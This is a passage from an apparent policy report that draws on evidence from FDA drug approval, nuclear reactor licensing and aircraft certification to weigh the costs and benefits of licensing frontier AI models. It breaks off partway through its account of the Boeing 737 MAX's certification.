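The cost of approval is easier to see with generic drugs, which are copies of drugs whose patents have expired. Doctors already have years of experience with the original, so a slow review of the copy does little to protect patients. In 2017 Congress told the FDA to give priority to drugs with few competing manufacturers, and its new commissioner, Scott Gottlieb, made competition a goal.

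Mulligan found that generic approvals rose from 54 a month in the two years before Gottlieb's appointment to 73 a month during his tenure. Retail drug prices, adjusted for inflation, fell by 1.5 percent after rising by 3.7 percent in the previous two years. Mulligan estimated that easier entry from 2012 to 2020 brought a net gain worth about 1 percent of the revenue a drug earned before its patent expired, after allowing for weaker incentives to invent new drugs. The price evidence is weaker than the approval figures because prices fell faster in the two years after Gottlieb left, by 5.1 percent, although approvals slowed to 61 a month.

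Mulligan's other case is the COVID-19 vaccines, for which the FDA sped up its normal process. Summaries of his work differ on how much a further six-month delay would have cost. The Becker Friedman Institute, a research centre at the University of Chicago, puts the cost to the United States at about $1 trillion, while the economics blog Offsetting Behaviour (2023) gives just under half a trillion. That is roughly $3 billion to $5 billion per day of delay. A vaccine in a pandemic is an extreme case, because almost everyone needs the same product at the same time, and few AI models would be as hard to replace.

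The vaccine case also revealed a risk of delay that earlier studies had missed. While people waited for approved products, many took remedies that the FDA did not regulate and nobody had shown to be safe. Mulligan (2022), in the published version of the paper, argues that a cost-benefit analysis is incomplete if it ignores this substitution. The same applies to AI if customers who cannot get a delayed American model turn to a foreign or open one with weaker safeguards.

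### Faster review after 1992

The closest thing to a test of faster review began in 1992, when Congress let the FDA charge companies for reviewing their drugs. In return, the agency promised to complete 90 percent of standard reviews within twelve months, later cut to ten. The target was six months for priority drugs, which offer a significant improvement over existing treatments. According to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008), critics said the law made the FDA too dependent on the industry's money.

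Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues (2004), in *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts*, used data on 662 approved drugs to estimate the law's effect on approval times. These were already falling by about 1.7 percent a year. On that trend they would have dropped from 24.2 months in 1991 to 20.4 months in 2002, but they fell to 14.2. The law therefore accounts for about six of the ten months saved, mostly in its first five years. The estimate depends on the assumption that the old trend would have continued. It also cannot show whether the money or the deadlines mattered more, because both were introduced at the same time.

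The generic drug programme suggests that neither deadlines nor fees automatically speed up approval. A 1984 law gave the FDA 180 days to decide on a generic but set no penalty for lateness, and the agency rarely met the limit. After Congress added fees in 2012, the median approval time rose from 32 months to 42 over the next three years, according to Mulligan. Fees may take years to shorten approval times when an agency starts with a large backlog.

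Berndt and colleagues also found that the FDA could meet its targets without approving drugs on time, because a letter listing an application's faults counts as a completed review. In the first five years of the fee law, only 14 percent of the standard drugs in their data had won approval at twelve months, and a tenth took more than 42 months. An AI agency could likewise meet a 90-day limit by sending each developer a list of questions on the last day. Unless the statute requires a final answer within the limit, an analyst should not assume that developers will wait only 90 days.

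Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2005), in *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, estimated that the faster approvals were worth $11 billion to $13 billion to drug companies and $5 billion to $19 billion to consumers, depending on how much companies could charge under patent. They estimated the combined gain at $18 billion to $31 billion, which they equated to 180,000 to 310,000 years of life. The version published in 2008 lowered the bottom of the dollar range to $14 billion.

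They compared this benefit with the harm from drugs that the FDA approved under the new law and later withdrew for safety reasons. Their extreme upper estimate of that harm was about 56,000 years of life lost, so the benefits exceeded the harm by at least three to one. But the ratio compares different kinds of numbers, because the years gained are dollars converted into an equivalent amount of health rather than a count of patients who lived longer. The years lost also leave out harm from drugs that stayed on the market and turned out to be more dangerous than the FDA had thought.

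A delay hurts users and sales much more than it raises research costs. For three groups of drugs, those against HIV, breast cancer and non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, Philipson, Sun and colleagues estimated that introducing the drugs a year earlier would save at most $33 million in research costs, far less than the gain to patients.

Slow review may also discourage companies from starting new projects. Chorniy and colleagues compared the drugs that companies had in development in 2006 with how long the FDA had recently taken to approve drugs for similar conditions. Where reviews had taken three months longer, companies had on average one fewer drug in development. This correlation may not be causal, because some diseases may be hard both to treat and to review. Chorniy and colleagues tried to correct for this by using the length of each drug's paperwork to measure difficulty. They also cite an earlier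 estimate, based on only nine observations, that cutting approval times by 10 percent raises research spending by 0.9 to 1.7 percent.

A much larger estimate comes from Philipson's 2026 report for the advocacy group Unleash Prosperity, which values a one-year cut in the FDA's process at more than $10 trillion, according to Fox Business' *The overlooked reason why new drugs take so long*. That figure covers the whole process, including the years of trials, so it is a poor guide to the value of a faster final review.

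### What deadlines did to safety

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, suspected that the new deadlines had led the FDA to rush some decisions. In March 2008 he and two colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that 14 percent of drugs approved just before a deadline later had serious safety problems, compared with 3 percent of other drugs. They counted a problem as serious if the FDA withdrew the drug or required a "black-box" warning, its strongest, on the label.

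The FDA said it could not reproduce these numbers. One of its officials added that the agency approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before a deadline, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. The agency's own count showed somewhat more withdrawals among such drugs, but the difference was not statistically significant, according to CTV News' *FDA deadlines may impact drug safety*. Carpenter admitted missing four or five black-box warnings and said the FDA had missed many others. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gave his corrected figures as 15 percent of 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5 percent of 226 others.

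Those percentages amount to about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second. At the second group's lower rate, the first group would have had only four or five problem drugs. The finding therefore depended on eight or nine extra drugs, which is why a few disputed warnings mattered so much.

*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) later gave stronger evidence for the claim. It first examined the timing of 1,034 approvals between 1950 and 2008. Once priority drugs had a six-month deadline, the FDA was about eight times as likely to approve a pending drug in its sixth month as in its fourth. By the eighth month, the approval rate had fallen to about a twelfth of its peak. Approvals did not cluster this way before the deadlines were introduced.

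Carpenter and colleagues then compared the safety records of 337 drugs approved after 1992. For drugs approved in the two months before a deadline, the odds of a later black-box warning were 3.3 times as high as for other drugs, and the odds of a safety withdrawal were 6.9 times as high. Withdrawals are rare, so the second figure is very imprecise, and the data are consistent with anything from about 1.5 to 32 times. They suspect that the agency cut short its consultations with outside experts and its work on warning labels, both of which come late in a review.

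Difficult drugs could also explain part of the pattern, since they take longer to review and so are more likely to reach the deadline. Carpenter and colleagues addressed this by matching similar drugs and comparing them with drugs that had spent the same time under review before 1992. Both checks supported their result, though neither can rule out hidden differences between the drugs.

Other research on speed and safety is mixed. Chorniy and colleagues cite three studies that found no link between the 1992 law and withdrawals, and a series by the economist Mary Olson that linked faster reviews to more adverse reactions. These results are compatible with Carpenter's, because extra staff may have made most reviews faster without making them worse, while the deadline harmed the minority of reviews that the agency was struggling to finish. Carpenter and colleagues accept that the deadlines may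 still have done more good than harm.

KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* noted in 2008 that no law requires the FDA to meet its deadlines. The agency's fear of losing fee income seems to have been enough to change its behaviour.

### Deriving a standard from the costs of the two errors

None of these studies shows how strict the FDA should be. *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) approaches that question by assigning a harm to each of the regulator's errors and choosing the standard of proof that minimizes the expected harm. The figures below come from an earlier version of the paper by Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015).

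A drug trial compares patients who take the drug with patients who do not. A useless drug will sometimes look effective by chance. The usual standard accepts a 2.5 percent chance of this, whatever the disease. Montazerhodjat and Lo argue that the right percentage depends on how much harm is done by rejecting an effective drug compared with approving an ineffective one.

"Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?" compares the harm of wrongly refusing a drug for pancreatic cancer with the harm of wrongly approving one. It measures harm on a scale from 0, for no loss of health, to 1, for death. Refusing a drug that works causes a harm of 0.71 per patient, which is the severity of the disease estimated from American data on deaths and disability. Approving a useless drug with side effects causes a harm of 0.07 per patient, so a wrongful refusal is about ten times as harmful as a wrongful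 approval. The paper also assumes that the drug has an even chance of working.

The trial produces a score that averages zero if the drug does nothing and some higher number, *m*, if it works. The value of *m* grows with the number of patients. If *R* is the cost of a wrongful refusal and *A* the cost of a wrongful approval, the expected cost is smallest when the agency approves any drug that scores above

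*m*/2 − ln(*R*/*A*)/*m*.

When the two errors are equally harmful, the logarithm is zero and the cutoff lies halfway between the two averages. As wrongful refusal becomes more harmful, the cutoff falls. The best trial for pancreatic cancer has 1,027 patients in each group, which makes *m* about 2.83. The cutoff is 1.42 − 0.82, or about 0.6, compared with 1.96 under the usual standard. A useless drug would exceed it by chance 27.9 percent of the time.

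The table applies both standards to 100 useless drugs and 100 effective ones, using trials of that size. The last column multiplies each error by its cost per patient.

| Standard | Useless drugs approved | Effective drugs refused | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual (2.5%) | 2.5 | 19 | about 14 |
| Cost-based (27.9%) | 28 | 1 | about 3 |

The looser standard lets through eleven times as many ineffective drugs but cuts the total harm by about four-fifths. For prostate cancer, whose severity is only 0.05 on the same scale, the best standard is 1.2 percent, which is stricter than the usual one. Montazerhodjat and Lo conclude that calling the FDA too cautious or too lax makes no sense without naming the disease.

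The answer depends heavily on the assumed costs. The model uses the same side-effect cost for every drug and does not account for the possibility of another thalidomide. A lower chance that drugs work would also raise the cutoff.

The FDA has adopted a related method for a narrower purpose. Bayesian statistics let researchers combine a trial's results with earlier evidence to estimate the chance that a treatment works. The agency accepted them for medical devices in 2010 but issued no equivalent guidance for drugs until recently, according to Undark's *Why the FDA Is Embracing Old Math for New Drugs* (2026). The FDA's draft guidance focuses on using these methods to judge whether a drug is safe and effective, and setting the standard of proof based on the harm from each error would be a further step.

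### What the studies leave out

A licensing requirement can prevent harm even if the regulator never refuses an application, because companies abandon drugs that they do not expect to pass. Grabowski and colleagues report that about two out of three drugs failed in human trials in the 1950s, and more than nine out of ten did by the 1970s. They count this increase as an added risk for innovators. But some of the abandoned drugs would have harmed patients, and dropping those was a benefit of the law, though nobody knows what share of the total they were.

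Rejected drugs are almost as hard to study. Carpenter and colleagues left them out partly because the FDA does not consistently release the data, and Chorniy and colleagues had review times only for drugs that the FDA eventually approved. Researchers can therefore count wrongful approvals after the fact but must infer wrongful refusals from falling numbers of new drugs.

Approval also produces evidence, because companies run large trials to meet the FDA's requirements and doctors then use the results to choose between treatments. Carpenter and colleagues quote an AIDS activist who had campaigned for faster approval and came to regret that drugs had reached patients without "rigorous data on their clinical efficacy". Approval may even enlarge the market for good drugs if it makes doctors and patients more willing to try new ones.

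Peltzman found some evidence against a large effect of this kind. If the 1962 rules had screened out disappointing drugs, new drugs should have kept their sales better afterwards, but they did not. This test compares new drugs with each other over time, however, so it would miss a general rise in trust in medicine. On balance, these gaps probably make drug regulation look worse than it is, so the studies are a better guide to the costs of a licence than to its net benefit.

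### What carries over to AI

The user-fee evidence applies most directly to AI licensing. Reviewers of AI models, like reviewers of drugs, need time and expertise, so the length of a review will probably depend on the agency's staff and budget as well as the statutory deadline. An analyst should estimate delays for both a well-funded and a poorly funded agency rather than assume that every review takes 90 days.

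A tight deadline would probably make an AI agency less likely to stop a dangerous model, too. The agency would face the same temptation to approve a difficult application on the last day, and developers and their customers would press it to do so. The size of the effect in drug approval should not be applied to AI, though, because it is based on a few dozen problem drugs and a very different kind of review.

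Other findings depend on features of drugs that AI lacks. The pill that patients take after approval is the same as the one in the trial, so the trial remains informative for years. AI developers update their models often, and users connect them to new tools that the agency never tested. One approval might therefore protect the public for a much shorter time, or the agency might have to review the same product repeatedly. For this reason, the finding that regulation roughly doubled the cost of a new drug cannot be applied directly to a new model.

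Drug regulators can also run controlled trials, which measure how often a treatment helps or harms people. An AI agency can test whether a model can help someone build a weapon, but it cannot run a trial to measure how often that help would lead to a catastrophe. The error-cost formula shows how much an AI agency would gain from better tests. Suppose again that 2 models in 100 are dangerous, and that approving a dangerous model costs 1,000 times as much as refusing a sound one. If the tests separated dangerous models from sound ones as clearly as the pancreatic cancer trial separates useless drugs from effective ones, the best policy would refuse about 36 percent of sound models. If the gap between the scores of dangerous and sound models were twice as wide, the best policy would refuse only about 1 percent of sound models and would also catch more dangerous ones.

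The most important difference between drugs and AI models is whom they harm. A bad drug mainly harms the people who take it, and they or their doctors can stop using it when they notice. That is much of the reason Peltzman could argue that the market dealt with ineffective drugs fairly well before 1962. The victims of a cyberattack or an engineered disease may never have used the model that made it possible, and the model's buyers may be satisfied with it. Peltzman's argument against the 1962 amendments is therefore much weaker when applied to AI licensing.

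## Evidence from nuclear reactor licensing

Reactor licensing is a closer precedent for a frontier AI licence than drug approval, because its main purpose is to prevent rare accidents that would mostly harm people who never chose the product. Since 1954, the United States has required a federal licence to build or run a commercial reactor. The Atomic Energy Commission issued these licences until 1975, when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over. Researchers have fairly good estimates of how long licensing took and what the time cost, but they know much less about how many accidents it prevented.

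### From two licences to one

A utility originally needed a construction permit before it built a reactor and an operating licence before it ran one. According to Linda Cohen's *Innovation and Atomic Energy* (1979), an application for a permit set off an antitrust review, an environmental review and two safety reviews, one by the Commission's staff and one by an advisory committee. A hearing followed, where opponents could present evidence. The Commission usually granted the permit before the utility had finished the design. Years later, the operating review covered the finished design and any safety issues the permit stage had left open.

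A training licence for AI would correspond to a reactor's construction permit, and a deployment licence to its operating licence. The training licence would settle fewer questions than a construction permit did, because AI developers often cannot predict a model's abilities before training it, whereas a utility knows roughly what its reactor will do.

Requiring separate licences to build and operate a plant also gave opponents two chances to stop it, the second after the utility had spent most of the money. New York State and Suffolk County fought the operating licence for the Shoreham plant, arguing that evacuating Long Island would be impossible. The utility eventually got the licence but never ran the plant commercially.

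In 1989 the NRC created a combined licence, which covers construction and operation in a single decision before building starts. The company must submit an essentially complete design, and inspectors later check the finished plant against criteria written into the licence. The AI equivalent would be permission to train a model and then release it if it passed tests specified in advance. Developers would not have to wait for a second licensing decision, but the approach would work only if tests written before training could catch dangers nobody had yet seen.

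Vogtle 3 and 4 in Georgia, which the NRC licensed in 2012, were the first reactors completed under a combined licence. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) reports that their estimated cost had risen from $14 billion to $25 billion by 2020. Issuing the licence in a single early decision removed one source of uncertainty, but evidently not the main one.

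Refusals have been extremely rare under either system. Every construction or operating application that failed in Andrew Benson's *Splitting the Uranium Triangle* (2022) did so because the utility withdrew it. Some utilities withdrew after the staff signalled that approval was unlikely, and the rest changed their plans. Cohen found that, by 1978, the Commission had required design changes in every construction application it approved. As with drugs, counting refusals would therefore miss much of the effect of licensing.

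### Where the time went

The average wait for a construction permit rose from 13 months for applications filed in 1966 to almost 38 months for those filed in 1970. The industry blamed procedural tricks by opponents. Cohen tested this claim with a sample of 116 reactors whose owners applied between 1966 and 1974. For the cases with complete histories, she estimated how much longer a permit took when opponents raised each kind of issue, controlling for the year of application.

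| Issue raised at the hearing | Extra months | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor accidents | 11.2 | 3.5 |
| Quality assurance, evacuation and security | 7.1 | 3.2 |
| Form of the environmental review | 6.4 | 3.4 |
| Safety in normal operation | 0.5 | 3.3 |
| Technical environmental questions | −2.2 | 2.9 |
| Procedure | −3.7 | 2.9 |

Cases involving accident issues took almost a year longer, but procedural disputes did not lengthen cases. The accident delays are surprising because the licensing boards rejected all 18 accident objections as too general to settle in a single case and, as Cohen points out, could have done so at the start. She concludes that the delays arose mainly because the Commission was unsure whether reactors were safe, and she warns that faster licensing might endanger the public. The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979, which partly melted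 a reactor's core, made that doubt look reasonable. However, plants with difficult sites or designs may have both attracted accident objections and needed longer reviews, which could also explain the correlation.

Some of the delay in licensing reactors achieved nothing. Nobody contested the Tennessee Valley Authority's application for its Hartsville plant, yet the permit took 32 months. Congress's auditor attributed about seven of those months to unnecessary delay. The Commission took 57 days to check that the application was complete, when its target was 30, and another 33 days to publish a short notice. At Forked River, another uncontested plant, officials took 26 months to assemble a licensing board.

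The Congressional Budget Office estimated that each month of delay cost $3.6 million, about a third of one percent of the construction cost. It counted only interest and replacement power. Cohen cites more complete estimates that are at least twice as high. At these rates, the 11 months of delay associated with accident issues would have added roughly 4 to 8 percent to the cost of a plant.

Permits for unusual designs may have taken longer. Fort St. Vrain was the only commercial reactor of the period cooled by gas instead of water. Its permit took 23 months, compared with an average of 13. One plant is weak evidence, but utilities also responded to long reviews by applying for permits for several identical units at once, some a decade before they would run. AI developers might likewise prefer small variations on an approved model to a safer but unfamiliar design.

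### Whether closer scrutiny improved safety

Cohen had no data on whether the longer reviews made reactors safer. Benson tried to find out from the reports that operators must file when, for example, a safety system fails or a reactor shuts down unexpectedly. He compared monthly reports from 115 reactors between 1984 and 2020 with how long the Commission had taken to license each one. He controlled for the reactor's age and size, the experience of its builders, state politics and other factors.

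A reactor whose operating review had taken 1 percent longer filed about 0.4 percent fewer reports. The estimate stayed between 0.27 and 0.51 percent when Benson tried other specifications. The average operating review lasted 21 months before a 1971 court ruling that forced the Commission to do full environmental reviews, and 82 months for applications filed afterwards. An increase of that size corresponds to about 42 percent fewer reports.

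He does not claim that the reviews caused the improvement. The Commission timed its operating decisions to coincide with the end of construction, so a long review often reflected slow construction. Adding construction time and cost to the analysis left the estimate almost unchanged, but slow builders may have differed in other ways. Most of the reported events were also minor, and whatever prevents them may not prevent the meltdowns that are the reason for licensing.

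Neither the length of the construction review nor the number of documents that state governments filed in opposition had a detectable relationship with safety, although reviews with more filings tended to be longer. At face value, this favours requiring only a deployment licence (option D) over adding a training licence (option E). However, the most important safety changes of the 1970s, such as better emergency cooling, applied to all reactors, so a comparison between reactors cannot detect the benefit of those changes.

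Experience after licensing seems to have mattered more than either review. The same reactors filed about 97 percent fewer reports in 2020 than in 1984. Some of the decline could reflect changes in what operators chose to report, but Benson notes that the plants' reliability also improved greatly. An AI agency that spent its whole budget on approvals and none on monitoring released models would miss this kind of learning.

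### How much regulation added to construction costs

Eash-Gates and colleagues estimate that the cost of building a US nuclear plant more than doubled each time the country's total nuclear capacity doubled. Costs began rising well before the Three Mile Island accident. According to the Cato Institute, they rose by 190 percent among the 48 reactors begun from 1967 onwards and finished before the accident.

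To find out why costs rose, Eash-Gates and colleagues divided the cost of a standard design into 61 parts. Between 1976 and 1987, 72 percent of the increase came from indirect costs, such as engineering services and supervision, rather than from materials and equipment. An official cost database from 1988 listed new safety rules, repeated redesign, rework and low morale among the causes, but did not quantify how much each contributed.

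They could separate the causes only for the containment building, the steel and concrete shell around the reactor. They attribute about 30 percent of its cost increase from 1976 to 2017 to safety inspections and related interference with site work. Another 30 percent came from research and redesign, and most of the remainder from a decline in workers' productivity not directly linked to safety rules. These shares are rough, and safety goals also influenced the redesign. The building's direct costs made up only 3 to 4 percent of the whole plant's cost.

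Forsyth, Larsen and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns*, estimate a similar share with a different method. They compared official cost models of two American plants from 1987, one typical and one well run. The typical plant cost $1.31 billion more, including interest, and took 26 months longer to build. They attribute 22 percent of the extra cost and 13 percent of the extra time to the regulator. But much of this result follows from the assumption that the regulator was to blame for all rework caused by unfinished designs. The comparison also omits any costs that regulation added to both plants, and these could be large.

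Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016), in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, collected costs for 349 reactors in seven countries. They found that costs rose much less in many countries than in the United States, and fell in some countries and periods. They concluded that nuclear technology has no inherent tendency to become more expensive. Because governments license reactors everywhere, these findings also suggest that licensing does not always make reactors more expensive.

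Two groups of critics disputed this. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler objected in *A Reply to "Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors"* that South Korea was the only country where costs had fallen in the modern era, and that its figures came from the national utility and had not been independently audited. The costs also left out interest during construction, which averages 46 percent of the up-front cost of an American reactor, as Gilbert, Sovacool and colleagues point out in *Cost Overruns and Financial Risk in the Construction of Nuclear Power Reactors*. Lovering, Nordhaus and Yip answered in *Apples and oranges* (2017) that interest rates and financing vary so much between countries and decades that including them would hide trends in construction itself.

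Both sides have a point, but the critics' figure is more relevant to an analysis of licensing because it includes interest, which is largely how delay raises the cost of a plant. Neither measure isolates the effect of requiring a licence, because all seven countries require one. At most, the comparison suggests that how a country licenses and builds reactors matters more than the licence requirement itself. If the estimates of 22 and 30 percent are roughly right, blaming licensing for the entire rise in American costs would overstate its effect several times over.

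### How little a clean record proves

Commercial reactors in the United States have had one partial meltdown, at Three Mile Island. Supporters of the NRC can credit licensing with this record, and opponents can reply that reactors were never as dangerous as people feared. The record cannot show which side is right.

Suppose that a reactor has a chance *r* of a serious accident each year. The chance of no accident in *n* reactor-years is approximately e^(−*rn*). To find the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record, set this chance to 5 percent and solve for *r*:

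*r* = ln(20)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*.

Benson's data cover 45,235 months of reactor operation, or about 3,770 reactor-years, without a meltdown. The upper bound on the meltdown rate is therefore 3/3,770, or about one per 1,260 reactor-years. At that rate, the country's 94 operating reactors would have a meltdown every 13 years on average. The NRC's benchmark is no more than one case of core damage per 10,000 reactor-years. It would take 30,000 reactor-years without an accident, or about 320 years at the present number of reactors, to show from the operating record alone that reactors meet this benchmark.

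Measuring what licensing contributed is harder still. If licensing had halved the risk, from two accidents per 10,000 reactor-years to one, the chance of no accidents in 3,770 reactor-years would be 69 percent with licensing and 47 percent without it. A clean record would be only about one and a half times as likely if licensing worked that well as if it did nothing. There is also no group of unlicensed commercial reactors to compare with the licensed ones.

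The NRC relies instead on engineering models. Analysts list the sequences of failures that could lead to a meltdown, estimate the chance of each failure from tests and experience, and combine these estimates. A 1975 government study put the risk of a meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, and the Three Mile Island accident happened within four years. One accident does not refute such an estimate, but these models can miss operator errors and multiple failures that share a cause.

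Low modelled probabilities also make it hard to justify precautions in dollars. After the 2011 Fukushima disaster, the NRC's staff recommended filtered vents for some American reactors, although the benefits they could quantify were smaller than the costs. They argued that another layer of protection was worthwhile because the models were uncertain. In 2013 the commissioners ordered stronger vents but did not require the filters.

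Break-even analysis can show how much the extra review had to reduce accident risk to justify its cost. At $3.6 million a month, the 11.2 months of delay that Cohen associated with accident issues cost about $40 million, or roughly $130 million in 2016 prices. Gilbert and colleagues cite an estimate of $166 billion for the damage from Fukushima. Ignoring discounting, the review broke even if it cut the chance of such an accident over the plant's life by 0.08 percentage points, or 1 in 1,250.

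That is a small reduction, but the risk was also small. Gilbert and colleagues cite a projection of an even chance of another accident on Fukushima's scale within 60 to 150 years. With about 400 reactors worldwide, this implies that each has a roughly 0.05 to 0.12 percent chance of such an accident over a 40-year life. The extra review would have had to remove at least two-thirds of that risk. But the projection describes reactors that regulators had already reviewed, and nobody knows how dangerous they would have been without review.

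An AI agency would learn even more slowly from a clean record. If developers released 30 frontier models a year and each stayed in use for two years, ten years would provide about 600 model-years. Ten years without a catastrophe would still be consistent with a yearly risk of 0.5 percent per model. With 60 models in use, that risk would mean a catastrophe about every three years. The models at the end of the decade would also be much more capable than those at the beginning, so the early years would provide little evidence about the later models. AI also lacks anything like the nuclear industry's data on how often pumps and valves fail, which an agency could use to build a risk model.

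### What replaced the missing reactors

When a utility delays or cancels a reactor, it often burns more coal or gas instead, and the pollution kills people. The Circular calls this side effect a countervailing risk. Anil Markandya and Paul Wilkinson estimated in *Electricity generation and health* (2007) that air pollution from European power stations caused about 24.5 deaths per terawatt-hour for coal, 2.8 for gas, and fewer than 0.1 for nuclear power. A large reactor generates about 8 terawatt-hours a year, so replacing its output would cause about 195 more deaths a year with coal and about 20 more with gas.

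These deaths can outweigh every other cost of delay. If coal plants supplied the missing power for 11.2 months, about 180 people would die. At an illustrative $10 million per death, the loss would be $1.8 billion, more than ten times the $130 million above. The extra review would break even only if it cut the lifetime chance of a Fukushima-scale accident by about 1.2 percentage points, at least ten times the entire risk implied by the projection. If gas plants supplied the power instead, the required cut would be about 0.2 points.

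Studies of actual closures confirm the effect. After Three Mile Island, the NRC inspected plants more strictly, and the Tennessee Valley Authority shut its reactors in 1985. Edson Severnini (2017) found that coal plants replaced most of the lost power and that babies in the most polluted counties weighed less at birth. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (2019) that Germany's closures caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year. Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen (2013) calculated that nuclear power had prevented 1.84 million deaths from air pollution worldwide by 2009, assuming fossil fuels would have supplied the power instead.

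Licensing explains only some reactor cancellations. Utilities also canceled projects because interest rates were high and forecasts of electricity demand were falling, and Koomey and colleagues note that 40 percent of American cancellations came before Three Mile Island. Some licensing delays did not hold up construction. Niagara Mohawk postponed construction of its Nine Mile Point plant by a year because customers were using less electricity than expected, shortly after the licensing board ruled that the plant would be useful.

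As with the pandemic vaccines, the cost of delaying an AI model depends on what people use in the meantime. In the nuclear case, replacing a reactor with coal instead of gas multiplies the deaths by about nine. If the delayed model would have prevented deaths, for example by improving medical diagnosis, the analysis should count those deaths too.

### Faster licensing since 2024

Congress and the president have recently tried to make reactors easier to approve. The ADVANCE Act of July 2024 told the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit nuclear power. It also cut fees for advanced reactor applicants. For some new reactors at existing nuclear sites, the NRC must finish its technical review within 18 months and reach a decision within 25.

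President Trump went further in May 2025 with Executive Order 14300, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. In it, he accused the NRC of guarding against remote risks without regard for the cost, and told it to weigh the economic and security benefits of nuclear power alongside safety. The NRC must decide on a new reactor of any type within 18 months. The order enforces this deadline by capping the hourly fees the NRC can charge applicants, so a slow review costs the agency money, much as missed targets threatened the FDA's fee income.

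The order also directed the NRC to reconsider its assumption that even the smallest dose of radiation carries some risk. In its cost-benefit analyses, the NRC values each unit of radiation exposure that a rule prevents (a person-rem) at $5,200. If it decided that small doses were harmless, the measured benefit of many safety rules would shrink even if the reactors stayed the same.

The order set a November 2026 deadline for finalising the new rules. The NRC had already proposed Part 53, a separate licensing route for advanced reactors, in October 2024. It expected the main saving to come from applicants needing fewer exemptions from rules written for water-cooled reactors. Such savings are easy to estimate because they consist of staff hours and consultants' fees. A change in the risk of a meltdown is far harder to value in dollars, so faster licensing can look more favourable in an analysis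 simply because its benefits are easier to quantify than its risks.

Reviews have already become faster. In December 2025 the NRC's staff finished its safety review of TerraPower's application to build an advanced reactor in Wyoming, about 18 months after accepting it. It will take much longer to learn whether faster reviews have reduced safety. If 20 reactors licensed under the new rules each ran for ten years without a serious accident, the upper bound on the yearly risk per reactor would still be 1.5 percent, or 150 times the NRC's benchmark. A decline in safety would probably show up sooner in the reports of minor events that Benson used.

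## Evidence from aircraft certification

Several of the 2026 proposals for regulating frontier AI are modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA approves aircraft before they carry passengers, and it can order repairs or ground a whole fleet afterwards. Aviation also has a long public record of accidents, which reactor licensing lacks. But there is less evidence on what certification itself has achieved than on what drug approval has achieved.

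### What the FAA approves

A manufacturer needs a type certificate, which approves the design. It can then apply for a production certificate, which the FAA's *Production Certificates* describes as approval to manufacture duplicates of that design. Each aircraft also needs an airworthiness certificate before it can fly. Approving the design and the factory separately makes sense because either can fail. In January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines jet in flight because four bolts were missing, although nothing was wrong with the approved design. Copies of an AI model are identical, so an AI licensing system could probably omit the production certificate.

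A manufacturer that changes an approved design can apply for an amended type certificate, and the FAA then concentrates on the changes. A regulator licensing frontier AI would face a similar decision about which model updates need a new licence.

The FAA also keeps regulating after approval. When it finds an unsafe condition, it issues an airworthiness directive, which owners must obey. Justia's *Federal Aviation Administration December 30, 2016* (2016) includes a directive that followed an incident in which a broken gear caused a helicopter engine to fail in flight.

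The manufacturer's own staff do much of the checking, because federal law lets the FAA delegate work to qualified people and companies. According to FAA's *Types of Organizational Designation Authorizations*, a company with delegated authority may make findings about a new design, but it may not issue the original or amended type certificate. The FAA insists that it has never let companies certify their own aircraft and that delegation gives it access to much more expertise.

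### How much safety certification adds

Large US airlines went from February 2009 to January 2025 without a passenger flight crash that killed more than one person. Certification deserves some of the credit, as do accident investigators, better pilot training, air traffic control, the threat of lawsuits and the airlines' fear of losing customers. These developed together, and every airliner had a certificate, so the record cannot show how many crashes certification prevented.

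Few studies try to separate the causes. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok isolated the effect of lawsuits in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2012). A 1994 law ended manufacturers' liability for most accidents in small aircraft more than 18 years old. Helland and Tabarrok found that the change made an accident about 14 percent less likely, apparently because owners and pilots took more care. They did not measure the effect of certification, but their result shows that a safety rule can change the behaviour of people it does not regulate.

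The closest thing to a group of uncertified aircraft is amateur-built planes, which do not need a type certificate. *The Safety of Experimental Amateur-Built Aircraft* (2012), a National Transportation Safety Board study, found that they made up nearly 10 percent of the U.S. fleet of private and other non-airline aircraft in 2011 but had 21 percent of its fatal accidents. They had about 2.4 times as many fatal accidents per aircraft as the rest of that fleet.

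Certification probably explains only part of this difference. Amateurs are less experienced builders than factory workers, and many of the accidents happened soon after an aircraft first flew or changed owners. The comparison also covers small planes, whose pilots may accept risks that airline passengers would not.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, reviewed the FAA's attempts to improve its approval process. Its report *Aviation Safety* (2010) concluded that FAA managers did not know whether their changes were having the intended effects. An analyst therefore cannot take a figure from aviation for the share of dangerous products that a licence stops.

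### How the 737 MAX passed review

The FAA's approval of the Boeing 737 MAX is the best-documented wrongful approval in aviation. To compete with a new Airbus model, Boeing fitted larger engines to the 737, a design the FAA had first certified in 1967. The engines made the aircraft less stable in some conditions, so Boeing added software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots.

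The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) traces how MCAS got through. Democratic staff wrote it, and its judgements of Boeing and the FAA are harsh, but it rests largely on internal documents:

- In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots will respond within four seconds.
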